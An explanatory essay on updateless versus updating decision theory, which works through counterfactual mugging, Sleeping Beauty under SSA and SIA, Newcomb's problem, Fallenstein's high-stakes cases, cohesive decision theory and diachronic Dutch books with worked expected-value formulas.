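# Updateless and anthropic decision-making: how the measure of possible worlds bears on what an agent should prefer

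## Possible worlds, measure and choosing before or after learning

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the outcome. The standard method is to give each possibility a weight, multiply the value of an option's outcome in each possibility by that weight, and choose the option with the highest total. Updateless decision theory concerns whether a possibility should keep its weight after the agent learns that it is false. Anthropic reasoning concerns how to weigh possibilities that contain different numbers of observers in the agent's position. Both bear on how much each possible world should count in the agent's choices.

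In the problem known as counterfactual mugging, a fair coin lands heads in world A and tails in world B. In A, someone asks the agent for $100. In B, nobody asks for anything, but a reliable predictor gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 in A. The agent now learns that it is in A. Paying would lose it $100 and gain it nothing there, although an agent disposed to pay receives $10,000 in B. Should B still count in the decision, and if so, how much? *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) used this problem as the first example for what became updateless decision theory.

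### Worlds, weights and updating

A possible world is a complete way things could be, including its whole history. A and B each stand for many worlds, but these differ only in details irrelevant to the choice, so each group can be treated as one world here. A measure gives every possible world a weight, which the agent uses when it adds up outcomes across worlds. The prior measure is the measure before the agent takes any observation into account. In the small case, it gives A and B a weight of one half each.

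Dai's *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* (2009) describes updating as a change in the measure of possible worlds. An event is a set of possible worlds, and its probability is the sum of their weights. An observer who sees event D sets the weight of every world outside D to zero, then scales up the remaining weights in proportion until they sum to one. This gives a hypothesis H the same probability as Bayes' rule: P(H|D) = P(D ∩ H)/P(D). If A and B each start at one half, an agent that updates on being in A raises A to one and lowers B to zero.

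A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. Only two policies matter in the small case, to pay when asked and to refuse when asked. The expected value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σ μ(w) · U(w, π)

where the sum runs over all possible worlds w, μ(w) is the measure of w, and U(w, π) is the utility of what happens in w if the agent follows π. The policy with the highest V under the prior measure is the best prior policy, or in the language of the literature the ex ante optimal policy. An updateless agent acts on the best prior policy even after an observation has ruled some worlds out.

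Suppose utility equals dollars, the predictor never errs and the agent starts with $100. Paying leaves it with nothing in A and $10,100 in B, so V(pay) = ½ · 0 + ½ · 10,100 = 5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100 in both worlds, so V(refuse) = 100. If the agent first updates on being in A, the same formula gives 0 for paying and 100 for refusing, so refusing now ranks higher.

Only the ratios between the measures affect such a ranking. The difference between the two policies is

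V(pay) − V(refuse) = 10,000 · μ(B) − 100 · μ(A)

and paying comes out ahead exactly when μ(B)/μ(A) is greater than 1/100. More generally, if one multiplies every μ(w) by the same positive number c, every V(π) also grows by the factor c and the policies keep their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* accordingly describes the rule that probabilities sum to one as largely a matter of convention. This matters for what is in dispute about updating. Rescaling the surviving worlds never changes a choice; setting the other worlds to zero sometimes does.

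The formula assumes that the value of what happens in one world does not depend on what happens in another. Dai also allows for agents whose preferences are not separable in this way, and gives them a utility function over lists of histories, one history for each world. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) describes the choice of a policy as an algorithm. Before any input arrives, the agent computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and keeps the best one, f*. When input X arrives, the agent returns f*(X) without computing any more expected utilities.

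In most ordinary choices, an updating agent and an updateless one choose the same way. If B contains no predictor, nothing the agent does in A affects B. B then adds the same amount to V under every policy, so dropping it does not change how the policies rank. *Towards a New Decision Theory* illustrates the point with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders of drawing is to state the share of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball. An agent that updated after every draw would state the same probabilities. With one decision-maker in each world, the two approaches can differ only where an act that follows one observation affects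 worlds where the agent observes something else.

### What the weights could stand for

The formula is silent on what μ represents. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai lists four readings:

- One possible world alone is real, and the weights express the agent's beliefs about which world that is.
- Every possible world is real, and the weights express the agent's beliefs about which of them it is in.
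- Some possible worlds are more real than others, and the weight of a world is its degree of reality, sometimes called "reality fluid".
- Every possible world is real, and the weights express how much the agent cares about each.

If μ is read as care, μ(w) is a care weight, which is how much the agent values what happens in w relative to other worlds. Dai finds some arbitrariness in the weights on every reading and leans towards care, where arbitrariness is least of a problem. Since V(π) multiplies measure by utility, two agents with the same μ and U will rank policies the same way even if one treats μ as belief and the other as care. They may still disagree about whether learning that they are in A is a reason to change μ.

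### Self-locating belief and Sleeping Beauty

The account of updating above depends on the simplifying assumption that every world contains the same number of observers, each with a perfect memory and a unique serial number. Dai makes this assumption to keep anthropic questions out. Without it, an agent can know which world it is in and still not know where in that world it is.

A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is within a world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) gives an example from the philosopher David Lewis. Two gods know every fact about the world they share, but neither knows which god he is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Lewis represented this missing knowledge with centred worlds, which are possible worlds with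 one individual and one time marked as "me, now".

Beliefs of this kind also cause a problem for the ordinary rule for updating. Under that rule, an agent who becomes certain of something stays certain of it. But someone who is certain at half past eleven that it is not noon should lose that certainty as time passes. According to the encyclopedia entry, there is general agreement that the rule needs amending for these beliefs, but there are several rival proposals for how to do it.

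The best-known test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) brought to wide attention. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her once, on Monday. On tails they wake her on Monday, put her back to sleep with a drug that erases her memory of the waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the whole arrangement, and the problem is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

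Some answer 1/2, because Beauty's credence, or degree of belief, in heads was 1/2 on Sunday and she already knew then that she would wake up, so she learns nothing about the coin on waking. Others answer 1/3, because if the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of all wakings would follow heads, and Beauty cannot tell her present waking from the rest.

Elga reaches 1/3 without counting repetitions. Beauty might be in any of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, Monday and Tuesday would look exactly alike to her, so she should give the two tails situations equal credence. If she learned instead that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the researchers could just as well toss the coin after waking her on Monday, and her credence that a future toss of a fair coin will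 land heads should be 1/2. She should therefore give heads and Monday the same credence as tails and Monday, which makes her credence in each of the three situations 1/3.

Elga accepts that, on this answer, Beauty's credence in heads moves from 1/2 to 1/3 even though she has received no evidence that rules out a possible world and has suffered no lapse of reason. He explains that her position in time has become relevant to how the coin fell, since heads is impossible if today is Tuesday. The shift violates Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which requires someone who is certain of what she will rationally believe tomorrow to believe it today. Lewis defended 1/2 in reply to Elga, and neither camp had won a decisive advantage by the time of Bostrom's *Sleeping Beauty and Self-Location* (2007).

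The two answers follow from two general rules, which *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong 2017) defines using this case. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), Beauty reasons as if she were a random member of a reference class of observers within each world, here all the wakings in the experiment. The heads world and the tails world each keep the probability of 1/2 that an outsider would give them, and Beauty divides the tails world's share equally between its two wakings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), she multiplies the weight of each world by the number of observers in her situation that it contains, which is one for heads and two for tails, so the ratio of heads to tails changes from 1:1 to 1:2.

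| Rule | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Heads on waking | Heads after learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SIA | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The last column is awkward for SSA. If the researchers toss the coin on Monday evening, SSA implies that Beauty, once she knows it is Monday, should assign a two-thirds chance of heads to a fair coin that has not yet been tossed. Armstrong traces the disagreement to three claims that cannot all be true: heads has probability 1/2 when Beauty wakes, it has probability 1/2 once she knows it is Monday, and she should get from the first probability to the second by ordinary updating. Carlsmith (2022) argues in *A Stranger Priority* that SIA is the better rule. Armstrong does not choose between them, partly because neither rule alone tells Beauty what to do. She will make the same decision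 at every waking, and whether she may take that into account depends on her decision theory.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Newcomb's problem is the standard case for distinguishing the two main decision theories. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) introduced it to philosophers. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A being with an excellent record of predicting such choices has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

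Causal decision theory ranks acts by their expected effects. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, the probability the theory assigns to an outcome must therefore reflect what the act causes, not merely what the act is evidence for. In Newcomb's problem, it favours taking both boxes, because the choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box and the other box adds $1,000 either way.

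Evidential decision theory ranks each act by the outcomes the agent should expect given that it performs that act, whether or not the act causes them. It favours taking only the opaque box. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) gives this choice an expected value of $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both boxes, when the predictor is right 99 percent of the time.

Both theories advise against paying the $100 in world A. The agent knows that it is in A, so paying neither causes it to receive $10,000 nor gives it any evidence that it will. The reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that agents of both kinds refuse when the request comes, but would have seen the value of agreeing if someone had asked them beforehand.

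### Two standpoints for reflection

An agent endorses a choice on reflection if it still approves of the choice after considering all the relevant facts and arguments. This definition doesn't specify whether the agent should judge the choice from its standpoint before or after learning which possible world it is in.

The agent may ask which policy it would have wanted to follow before learning, when A and B were both possible. It then approves of paying, which scores 5,050 against 100 for refusing. It may also ask which act does best now that it knows it is in A. In that case it approves of refusing, which leaves it $100 better off.

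A version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes divides people along the same line. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz holds that the rational agent takes both boxes, since it can see what they contain and is sure to gain an extra $1,000. He grants that almost everyone who takes one box gets $1 million, while most people who take both get $1,000. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose theory he is criticising, take one box because they judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent.

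The agent that refuses in A can calculate V(pay) correctly, and the agent that pays knows that the $10,000 is in a world it is not in, so ignorance does not explain their disagreement.

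## The case for choosing a policy before learning which world you are in

Under updateless decision theory, the agent should pay. Wei Dai set out the theory in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, about five months after Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) introduced the $100 and $10,000 problem, according to the dates in *Timeline of decision theory*. The agent lists its possible policies, values each using the prior measure, and follows the best one. This procedure defines the right choice but is rarely a practical way to find it. An agent with two possible acts and ten possible observations has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, policies to compare.

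### How an act in one world can matter in another

Dai describes the agent as a program S that takes all its memories and perceptions as input X and returns a decision Y. To choose between two outputs, the agent works out what would follow if S returned each of them on X. Any program that runs S on X as a subroutine receives whatever S returns, and any program logically equivalent to S returns the same output. Dai treats the physical universe as a program that runs S, so choosing Y settles what happens wherever the universe contains S with input X, or something whose result depends on what S would do with X.

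A predictor is of this second sort. In counterfactual mugging, nobody in world B asks for money, so S never receives the input "asked for $100" there, but the predictor works out what S would return for it. If S would return "pay", the predictor will very probably conclude that the agent pays, and the agent in B will get $10,000. The agent in A counts this as a consequence of its output, although nothing it does in A causes anything in B.

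Dai's agent has no separate step for updating. It can ignore any world where S never receives X and nothing depends on how S would answer X. Updating removes those worlds too, but it also removes B.

Dai left open how an agent should estimate the consequences of mathematical facts that it cannot prove, and assumed for the time being that a "mathematical intuition" supplies the estimates. This matters in counterfactual mugging, where the agent has a reason to pay only if the predictor's conclusion depends on the agent's output. If the predictor went by the agent's age or home town, the agent would gain nothing in B by paying.

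Another weakness of the 2009 version was that it chose an output for one input at a time. Suppose two copies of an agent sit in rooms numbered 1 and 2, each must press a left or a right button, and both win if they press different ones. Neither copy can tell which button is better without knowing what the other will press. If they compare whole policies, both find that "left in room 1, right in room 2" wins, as does the reverse. Since they run the same program, they settle on the same policy. Dai used a game of this kind to correct the theory in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy* (2010), and the algorithm McAllister describes includes the correction.

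### When updating gives the same answer

Let o(w) be the observation the agent makes in world w. Suppose the payoff in each world depends only on the act the agent performs there, so that U(w, π) = u(w, π(o(w))), where u(w, a) is the utility of performing act a in w. One can then group the worlds by what the agent observes in them:

V(π) = Σₒ [ Σ μ(w) · u(w, π(o)) ]

The outer sum runs over the possible observations, and the inner sum runs over the worlds where the agent observes o. Each inner sum depends on the policy only through the act π(o), so the agent can maximise V by finding the best act for each observation separately.

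Updating finds the same acts. Write μ(o) for the total measure of the worlds where the agent observes o. Updating on o divides each of their measures by μ(o), so for any act a,

Σ μ(w) · u(w, a) = μ(o) · Σ μ(w|o) · u(w, a)

The right-hand side is the expected utility of act a after updating, multiplied by μ(o). Since μ(o) is the same positive number for every act, the two sums rank the acts in the same order. An agent that updates and then picks the best act after each possible observation will therefore carry out the policy that is best under the prior, even though it never considered that policy.

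Counterfactual mugging breaks the condition. What the agent observes in B is that nobody asks it for money, yet the payoff in B depends on π(asked), the act it would perform if someone did:

V(π) = μ(A) · u(A, π(asked)) + μ(B) · u(B, π(asked))

Both terms depend on the same act, but only the first comes from a world where the agent is asked, so an agent that updates on being asked discards the second. The two procedures may still happen to agree. For example, if the reward in B were $50 and the worlds had equal measure, both would favour refusing.

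Comparing policies instead of acts is not enough if the agent has already updated on its observations. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) represents decision problems as causal diagrams that include the agent's decision rule as well as its decision. It concludes that an agent who wants to act as it would ideally have precommitted to act must both choose a rule and stop conditioning on its observations. If the agent in A updates before comparing "pay when asked" with "refuse when asked", B already has measure zero, so refusing still wins.

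*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that agents who choose policies outperform agents who condition on their observations whenever the two differ. A policy-choosing agent can choose any policy, including the one an updating agent ends up following, so the updating agent cannot have a higher V than the best policy. It may have a lower one, because it cannot always act as though it had chosen a policy. An updating agent can accept this, but "outperform" here means doing better on average across worlds weighted by the prior measure, and once the agent knows it is in A, it no longer accepts that average as the standard.

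### The price of the other world

At equal measure, Nesov calculates, paying is worth $4,950 more than refusing. If the reward world has measure p and the other world 1 − p, the advantage of paying is

10,000p − 100(1 − p) = 10,100p − 100

which is positive exactly when p > 1/101.

| Measure of the reward world | Prior value of paying |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | $4,950 |
| 1/10 | $910 |
| 1/101 | $0 |
| 1/1000 | −$89.90 |

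An updating agent refuses in every row.

Nesov sets up the case so that paying brings the agent no benefit in A. The offer will never recur, and the agent hears of it only after the coin has landed. If quantum mechanics produces many branches, the coin lands the same way in nearly all of them by measure, so the agent cannot be paying for the sake of its counterparts in other branches.

The predictor need not be perfect. Suppose it rewards payers with probability r and, by mistake, rewards refusers with probability s. If the worlds have equal measure, paying is better when 10,000(r − s) > 100, so r need only exceed s by more than one percentage point.

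A reader of Nesov's post raised a more awkward objection by imagining a second predictor, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay the first. If an agent meets the second predictor with probability q and otherwise meets Nesov's, payers expect $4,950(1 − q) and refusers expect $10,000q, so paying is better only if q is below about 33 percent. Others in the discussion replied that the problem stipulates Nesov's predictor, while the second is only a remote possibility. An updateless agent cannot quite use that reply, because it still counts the worlds that contain the second predictor after meeting Nesov's. To justify paying, it must have given the second predictor little measure from the start, so its verdict is no more reliable than its prior.

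The structure also appears in cases without a superhuman predictor. In a card game in *Embedded Agency* (2019), the predictor is Bob, who only has to understand how Alice thinks. Alice draws a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob. He then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, Bob states zero and she loses nothing. If she always shows her low cards, however, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high one, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob states one half and she loses 25 cents either way. Before she draws, her best policy is therefore to hide even a low card, accepting a certain loss of 25 cents for the sake of the world in which she drew a high one.

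*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a blackmailer who releases a harmful computer virus only if he is confident that the victim will pay to stop it. Once the virus is out, the victim loses less by paying than by refusing. But an agent whose policy is to refuse gives the blackmailer no reason to release the virus, so the best policy is to refuse even after seeing that it has been released.

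### Fallenstein's cases

Because $100 is a small sum, someone might agree to lose it without feeling the full force of the objection. Benja Fallenstein's *SUDT* (2014) describes a version with far higher stakes. A predictor has tossed a coin with a 1/1000 chance of heads, and it has landed heads. The agent must choose H or T. Before the toss, the predictor forecast which letter the agent would choose if the coin landed heads. If the coin had landed tails, the predictor would have acted on that forecast. The possible outcomes are that the predictor builds a benevolent artificial intelligence or destroys the world.

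| Agent's choice if the coin lands heads | Coin lands heads (measure 1/1000) | Coin lands tails (measure 999/1000) |
|---|---|---|
| H | Good outcome | World destroyed |
| T | World destroyed | Good outcome |

If the good outcome has utility 1 and the bad one 0, V(H) is 1/1000 and V(T) is 999/1000. Unlike an updating agent, which chooses H, the updateless agent chooses T even though it knows that the coin landed heads and that its choice will destroy the world it lives in.

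Fallenstein defends T using the idea of a logical zombie, a mathematically possible conscious experience that nothing physical realises. If the coin had landed tails, the agent who sees heads would be a logical zombie, yet the predictor's forecast would still depend on what that agent would choose. The zombie would reason "I am conscious, so I exist, so the coin landed heads", just as the real agent does. No rule can restrict this inference to agents who really exist, and a rule that allows it gives up the good outcome in 999/1000 of the prior measure. Fallenstein thinks the case for T is even clearer if every possible experience occurs. This is a good argument for having a rule that chooses T. But the agent in the heads world still knows what T will do there, and anyone who judges an act by its effects in the actual world can accept every step and still choose H.

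The same post discusses a problem by another writer, Psy-Kosh, in which observation only makes the other worlds improbable. The predictor puts a million people in separate rooms. On heads it asks all of them to choose, and the good outcome requires everyone to choose H. On tails it asks one person at random, who must choose T. Heads still has a chance of 1/1000, but being asked is a million times likelier on heads, so the odds for a person who is asked move from 1:999 to about 1,001:1 in favour of heads. If everyone reasons this way and assumes that the others will choose alike, they all choose H, and humanity survives in only 1/1000 of the prior measure. If instead n people would choose T, with n at least one, the prior chance of the good outcome is

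V = (999/1000) · (n/1,000,000)

which is highest when all million choose T. A single person who departed from a unanimous H would reduce V from one in a thousand to about one in a million, so the better policy comes to light only when one compares plans for the whole group. Fallenstein accepts 1,001:1 as a statement of what each person should believe, but denies that they should multiply utilities by it. Each of the million people asked on heads would be counting the whole of a single shared outcome, an error that some defenders of updating avoid by giving each person only a share of the responsibility.

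Fallenstein's further argument covers cases where an agent's policy affects whether the version of it that makes the choice exists. In the example, an agent wakes in the year 2100 and a predictor hands it a button that, if pressed, harms the agent and does nothing else. The predictor hands over the button only if humanity has flourished and the predictor expected the agent to press, or if humanity has died out and the predictor expected the agent not to press. The prediction had no influence on humanity's fate.

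Suppose flourishing and extinction have equal prior measure and utilities of L and 0, pressing the button lowers utility by 1, and the predictor errs with a small probability ε. The agent gets the button in half of the prior measure under either policy, so V(press) = L/2 − 1/2 and V(refrain) = L/2, which makes refraining better. If the agent instead evaluates each policy after updating on having the button, the ranking can change. If it would press, humanity has almost certainly flourished, and the expected utility is (1 − ε)L − 1. If it would refrain, humanity has almost certainly died out, and the expected utility is εL. When L is large, the agent therefore presses, even though pressing harms it and can't affect whether humanity survives.

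This is a serious problem for that way of updating and for evidential decision theory, which also treats pressing the button as good news about the past. But a causal decision theorist can refrain from pressing, whatever her credence that humanity survived, because pressing cannot change whether it did. The case is therefore no objection to the common approach of updating and then choosing by causal decision theory.

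### Updating as indifference to other worlds

Someone might defend updating as a preference. Let m(w, π) be 1 if the agent who has to make the choice exists in w under policy π, and 0 otherwise. The agent keeps the whole prior measure but maximises Σ μ(w) · m(w, π) · U(w, π). It doesn't care what happens in worlds where it does not exist as the observer making this choice, though it never treats them as impossible. Whenever m is the same under every policy, this agent chooses exactly as an updating agent does, because updating only divides the sum by a constant. It therefore refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

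Fallenstein objects that this assigns a value to not existing, which ordinary updating does not do. Adding the same constant to every utility normally changes no choice, but here it can. Suppose a predictor creates an agent only if it predicts that the agent will press a button. Pressing then scores the measure of that world times its utility, and refraining scores zero, so the choice depends on whether that utility is above or below an arbitrary zero point. The indifferent agent also presses the harmful button in 2100. Fallenstein also doubts that anyone has such preferences, because someone who did would not care about a version of themselves that was identical until five seconds ago and then received no button.

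A reader of *SUDT* suggested a weaker form of the proposal that is harder to dismiss: the agent might care about its own survival and enjoyment and give no weight to outcomes in worlds it does not inhabit. Fallenstein answered that a decision theory takes preferences as given, and that an agent who did not care whether things went well without it should choose H, even on updateless grounds. Updateless decision theory therefore recommends paying in counterfactual mugging only if the agent's preferences extend to B. In the same discussion, Dai was not totally sure that his theory handles the problem correctly, because he thought the theory was incompatible with ordinary selfishness.

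### Resolute choice and cohesive decision theory

Philosophers had studied a similar conflict in plans that unfold over time. In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, published in 1990, an agent adopts a plan and carries it out even at points where it would choose differently if deciding afresh. A resolute agent that had decided before the toss to pay would pay when asked, but Nesov's agent made no such decision because it did not know about the offer.

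In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) develops a rule that does not need an earlier plan. He starts from a case by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve in turn within two minutes. Eating the first piece is worth ½ to her, the second ¼, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, a loss of 10. No single piece determines whether she takes infinitely many, so she always does better to accept the one on offer. She therefore takes them all and ends up nine units worse off than if she had taken none.

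If Eve could bind herself at the start to stop after 100 pieces, she would have nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that she suffers from an inability to bind herself and that standard decision theory is not at fault. Meacham rejects this defence. An agent who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different problem, and her success in that problem does not excuse a theory that leads her to disaster in this one. He does accept that a rule is not to blame if no rule could avoid the bad result without binding, but he constructs one that can. It values a strategy s by

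CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) · iu(w)

where a strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, iu is the agent's initial utility function, and ic(w : s) is the initial credence it gives to w on the supposition that it follows s. Cohesive decision theory, as he calls it, prescribes the act that belongs to the strategy with the highest value. This is the act the agent would have bound itself to if it could, and the rule requires neither willpower nor foresight. It therefore applies to Nesov's agent, who had no warning.

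Cohesive decision theory is very close to following the best prior policy, but its verdict depends on whether one reads "on the supposition that" causally or evidentially. Meacham describes a Newcomb problem in which the predictor makes its prediction before the agent is born. A causal agent that can bind itself will still take both boxes, because binding cannot influence a prediction already made. Likewise, a causal agent would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging if the prediction came before anything it could affect. To reach Dai's verdict, one must also let the prediction depend on the policy without being caused by it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* describes Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory as updatelessness combined with an alternative notion of causality.

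One advantage of choosing a strategy in advance is that the agent will not wish it had a different decision rule. Meacham calls a rule self-recommending if the strategies its followers carry out are among those it ranks highest. He considers only agents who expect to update correctly, keep the same utilities and stick to the rule. Even for them, evidential decision theory fails this test in the transparent-box Newcomb problem, where its followers take both boxes though it ranks taking one box higher beforehand. Causal decision theory fails it in the apple case. A rule that selects the best strategy by the agent's initial credences passes by construction when tested from the initial standpoint. But an agent in A that applies the test with its updated credences will rank refusing first, so the test favours policy choice only if the earlier standpoint already has authority over the later one.

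### Paying for a world that is not actual

The most obvious objection is that the agent gives up something real for the sake of a world it knows is not actual. Nesov himself says that paying seems absurd from the agent's position after the toss.

A common reply is that if the agent had known about the offer before the toss, it would have wanted to commit itself to paying. It could, for instance, have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused. Even an updating agent would then pay, since refusing would cost it ten times as much. A commenter on Nesov's post concluded that someone who wants to be the sort of person who does X in situation Y had better do X when Y arises. Another replied that the coin had already landed and that paying could not improve the chance of anything.

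The second commenter has a point. The contract works by changing the payoffs in A, and without it the agent faces no penalty for refusing. Meacham's argument against Arntzenius and his co-authors applies here too. If the binding version is a different problem, so that success there does not excuse failure without binding, then the fact that a bound agent would have paid does not by itself show that an unbound agent should.

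The reply also doesn't cover every case in which updateless decision theory recommends paying. Suppose the coin landed long before anyone was born, and the other result would have turned the sky green. Everyone who has ever seen the sky could tell that this coin offered them nothing, so an agent that updated on what it saw would never have had a reason to commit to paying. Fallenstein at first concluded that one should refuse in such a case, but later came to favour paying because merely possible people under a green sky would reason in the same way. This defence rests on the prior measure rather than on anything the agent would have wanted to do at some point in its life. *Embedded Agency* warns that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation.

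*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating these verdicts as cooperation with one's past self, an idea from outside decision theory that leads to the same recommendations. This makes paying look less strange, since people often honour commitments after the benefit has gone. But Nesov's agent made no promise, and in the green-sky case there is no past self who could have gained from the arrangement.

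A general complaint is that an agent should act on its current credences, not its initial ones. Meacham replies that if "should" already means maximising expected utility by current credences, the complaint assumes the theory in dispute. He thinks the case for cohesive decision theory rests on how well its prescriptions fit our intuitions about cases. Those intuitions favour choosing a policy much more strongly in Eden than in counterfactual mugging. Eve ends up worse off in the only world there is, so it is easy to see what she would gain from a better strategy, whereas the agent who pays in counterfactual mugging ends up worse off in the actual world.

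Online discussion of Nesov's problem produced a symmetrical version that falls between the two. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, then gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Payers end up $9,900 ahead in both worlds, and refusers get nothing in either. A causal agent that updates on the coin still refuses, because paying costs $100 and the reward depends on what it would have done in the other world. In this version, one can prefer to be a payer without valuing anything that happens in a non-actual world. An opponent of paying can accept this and still refuse in Nesov's version. There, the agent in A gets nothing from its policy, so it has a reason to pay only if B keeps some weight after the agent learns that it is not in B.

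## The case for updating on where you find yourself

An updating agent that refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging can accept that payers do better under the prior measure, and that it would have bound itself to pay if offered the chance. It refuses because it is deciding what to do now, and its evidence bears on what that act will achieve. Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) defends this view for agents that follow evidential decision theory (EDT) and also update on their position within a world, using SIA or a version of SSA.

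His agent takes whichever available act has the highest expected utility, using credences updated on everything it knows when it chooses. Making a commitment counts as an act. If the agent can bind itself before a coin toss, and the policy it would be bound to looks best at that time, it should do so, and it then has no later decision to make. An agent that never had the chance still has every option open. It would have wanted to be bound, but that doesn't remove any of those options or change what they would bring about, so it has no reason to comply with a commitment it never made.

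DiGiovanni is answering the argument that updating agents fail by a standard they should themselves accept. The usual evidence for this argument is a set of bets against Sleeping Beauty. He does not claim to refute someone who holds, as a basic principle, that choices should be optimal under some prior.

### Sure losses for Sleeping Beauty

Briggs published the bets in *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010). Beauty may take one bet on Sunday, before she falls asleep, and another each time she wakes. DiGiovanni's version uses the following dollar amounts, where ε is a small positive sum.

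| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +15 + 2ε | −15 + ε |
| Bet at each waking | −20 + ε | +5 + ε |
| Total if she takes every bet | −5 + 3ε | −5 + 3ε |

On Sunday she gives heads a probability of 1/2, so the Sunday bet is worth 3ε/2 and she takes it. Suppose she updates by SIA and reasons evidentially. When she wakes, her credence in heads is 1/3. She also knows that if the coin landed tails, she will choose alike at both wakings, so she counts the tails winnings twice:

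⅓(−20 + ε) + ⅔ · 2(5 + ε) = 5ε/3

She therefore takes the waking bet too, and loses almost $5 however the coin landed. Philosophers call such a set of bets, spread out over time, a diachronic Dutch book.

The loss comes from combining SIA with evidential reasoning. Viewed from Sunday, a dollar won at each tails waking should count twice as much as a dollar won at the heads waking, because Beauty would receive it twice. Only two of the four possible approaches give this ratio.

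| Beauty's method | Credence, tails to heads | Tails wakings she counts | Combined weight, tails to heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA, causal | 2:1 | 1 | 2:1 |
| Credence 1/2, evidential | 1:1 | 2 | 2:1 |
| SIA, evidential | 2:1 | 2 | 4:1 |
| Credence 1/2, causal | 1:1 | 1 | 1:1 |

The agent in the last row also loses about $5 whether the coin lands heads or tails, but through different bets. On Sunday it accepts a bet that loses $15 on heads and wins slightly more than $15 on tails. At each waking it accepts a bet that wins slightly more than $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails.

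DiGiovanni replies that Beauty never chooses the two bets as a combination. If she can commit herself on Sunday, she sees that the bets together guarantee a loss and commits to taking only the Sunday bet. If she can't, she decides about the waking bet when she wakes, and by then she thinks tails likely enough to make it worth taking. Accepting or refusing it doesn't change what she won or lost on the Sunday bet.

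In the discussion below his post, DiGiovanni cites the philosopher Brian Hedden for a more general form of this reply. Separate people can each act sensibly and still produce a result that is bad for all of them. For judging rationality, Hedden sees no important difference between separate people and one person at different times. So he thinks a Dutch book argument with bets spread over time begs the question, because it assumes that a person's earlier and later selves must be irrational if together they are sure to lose.

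This answers the charge of inconsistency, but Beauty still loses money. The Sunday bet only makes the loss certain, since the waking bet alone has an expected value of about −$5 from Sunday's standpoint. She also ends up poorer than if she had refused every bet, whichever world is actual, so one can object to her betting without giving any weight to a non-actual world.

One reader replied that agents who expect such losses have a reason to modify themselves, if they can, so that they no longer update. Most of the universe's decision-makers would then descend from agents that had done so, and it would be strange if updating were correct and almost nobody did it. DiGiovanni agrees that an agent should bind itself in this way, using the credences it has at the time. The descendants would not update, because their predecessor had bound them. DiGiovanni has no such predecessor, so he sees no reason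 to imitate them.

### Counting the same copies twice

The researcher Paul Christiano objects to the betting odds themselves, whether or not they lead to a sure loss. In his example, an agent gives a mathematical statement a probability of 50 percent and checks it on a calculator that is wrong 1 percent of the time. If the calculator displays "true", he thinks the agent should bet as if it were 99 percent confident. Suppose a hundred copies of the agent do this, and all of them care about their combined winnings. If the statement is true, about 99 of them see "true", and if it is false, about one does. An agent that updates on seeing "true" gets odds of 99 to 1. If it also reasons that every copy that sees "true" will bet as it does, it applies the 99-to-1 ratio a second time and bets at 9,801 to 1.

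A reader of DiGiovanni's post compared combining SIA with evidential decision theory to mixing purple paint, where you can add the red before or after the blue, but adding it both times gives the wrong colour. DiGiovanni answered that SIA is a rule for forming beliefs and evidential decision theory is a rule for making choices, so they are not two ways of doing the same thing. He also rejects the aim of matching the odds that look best beforehand.

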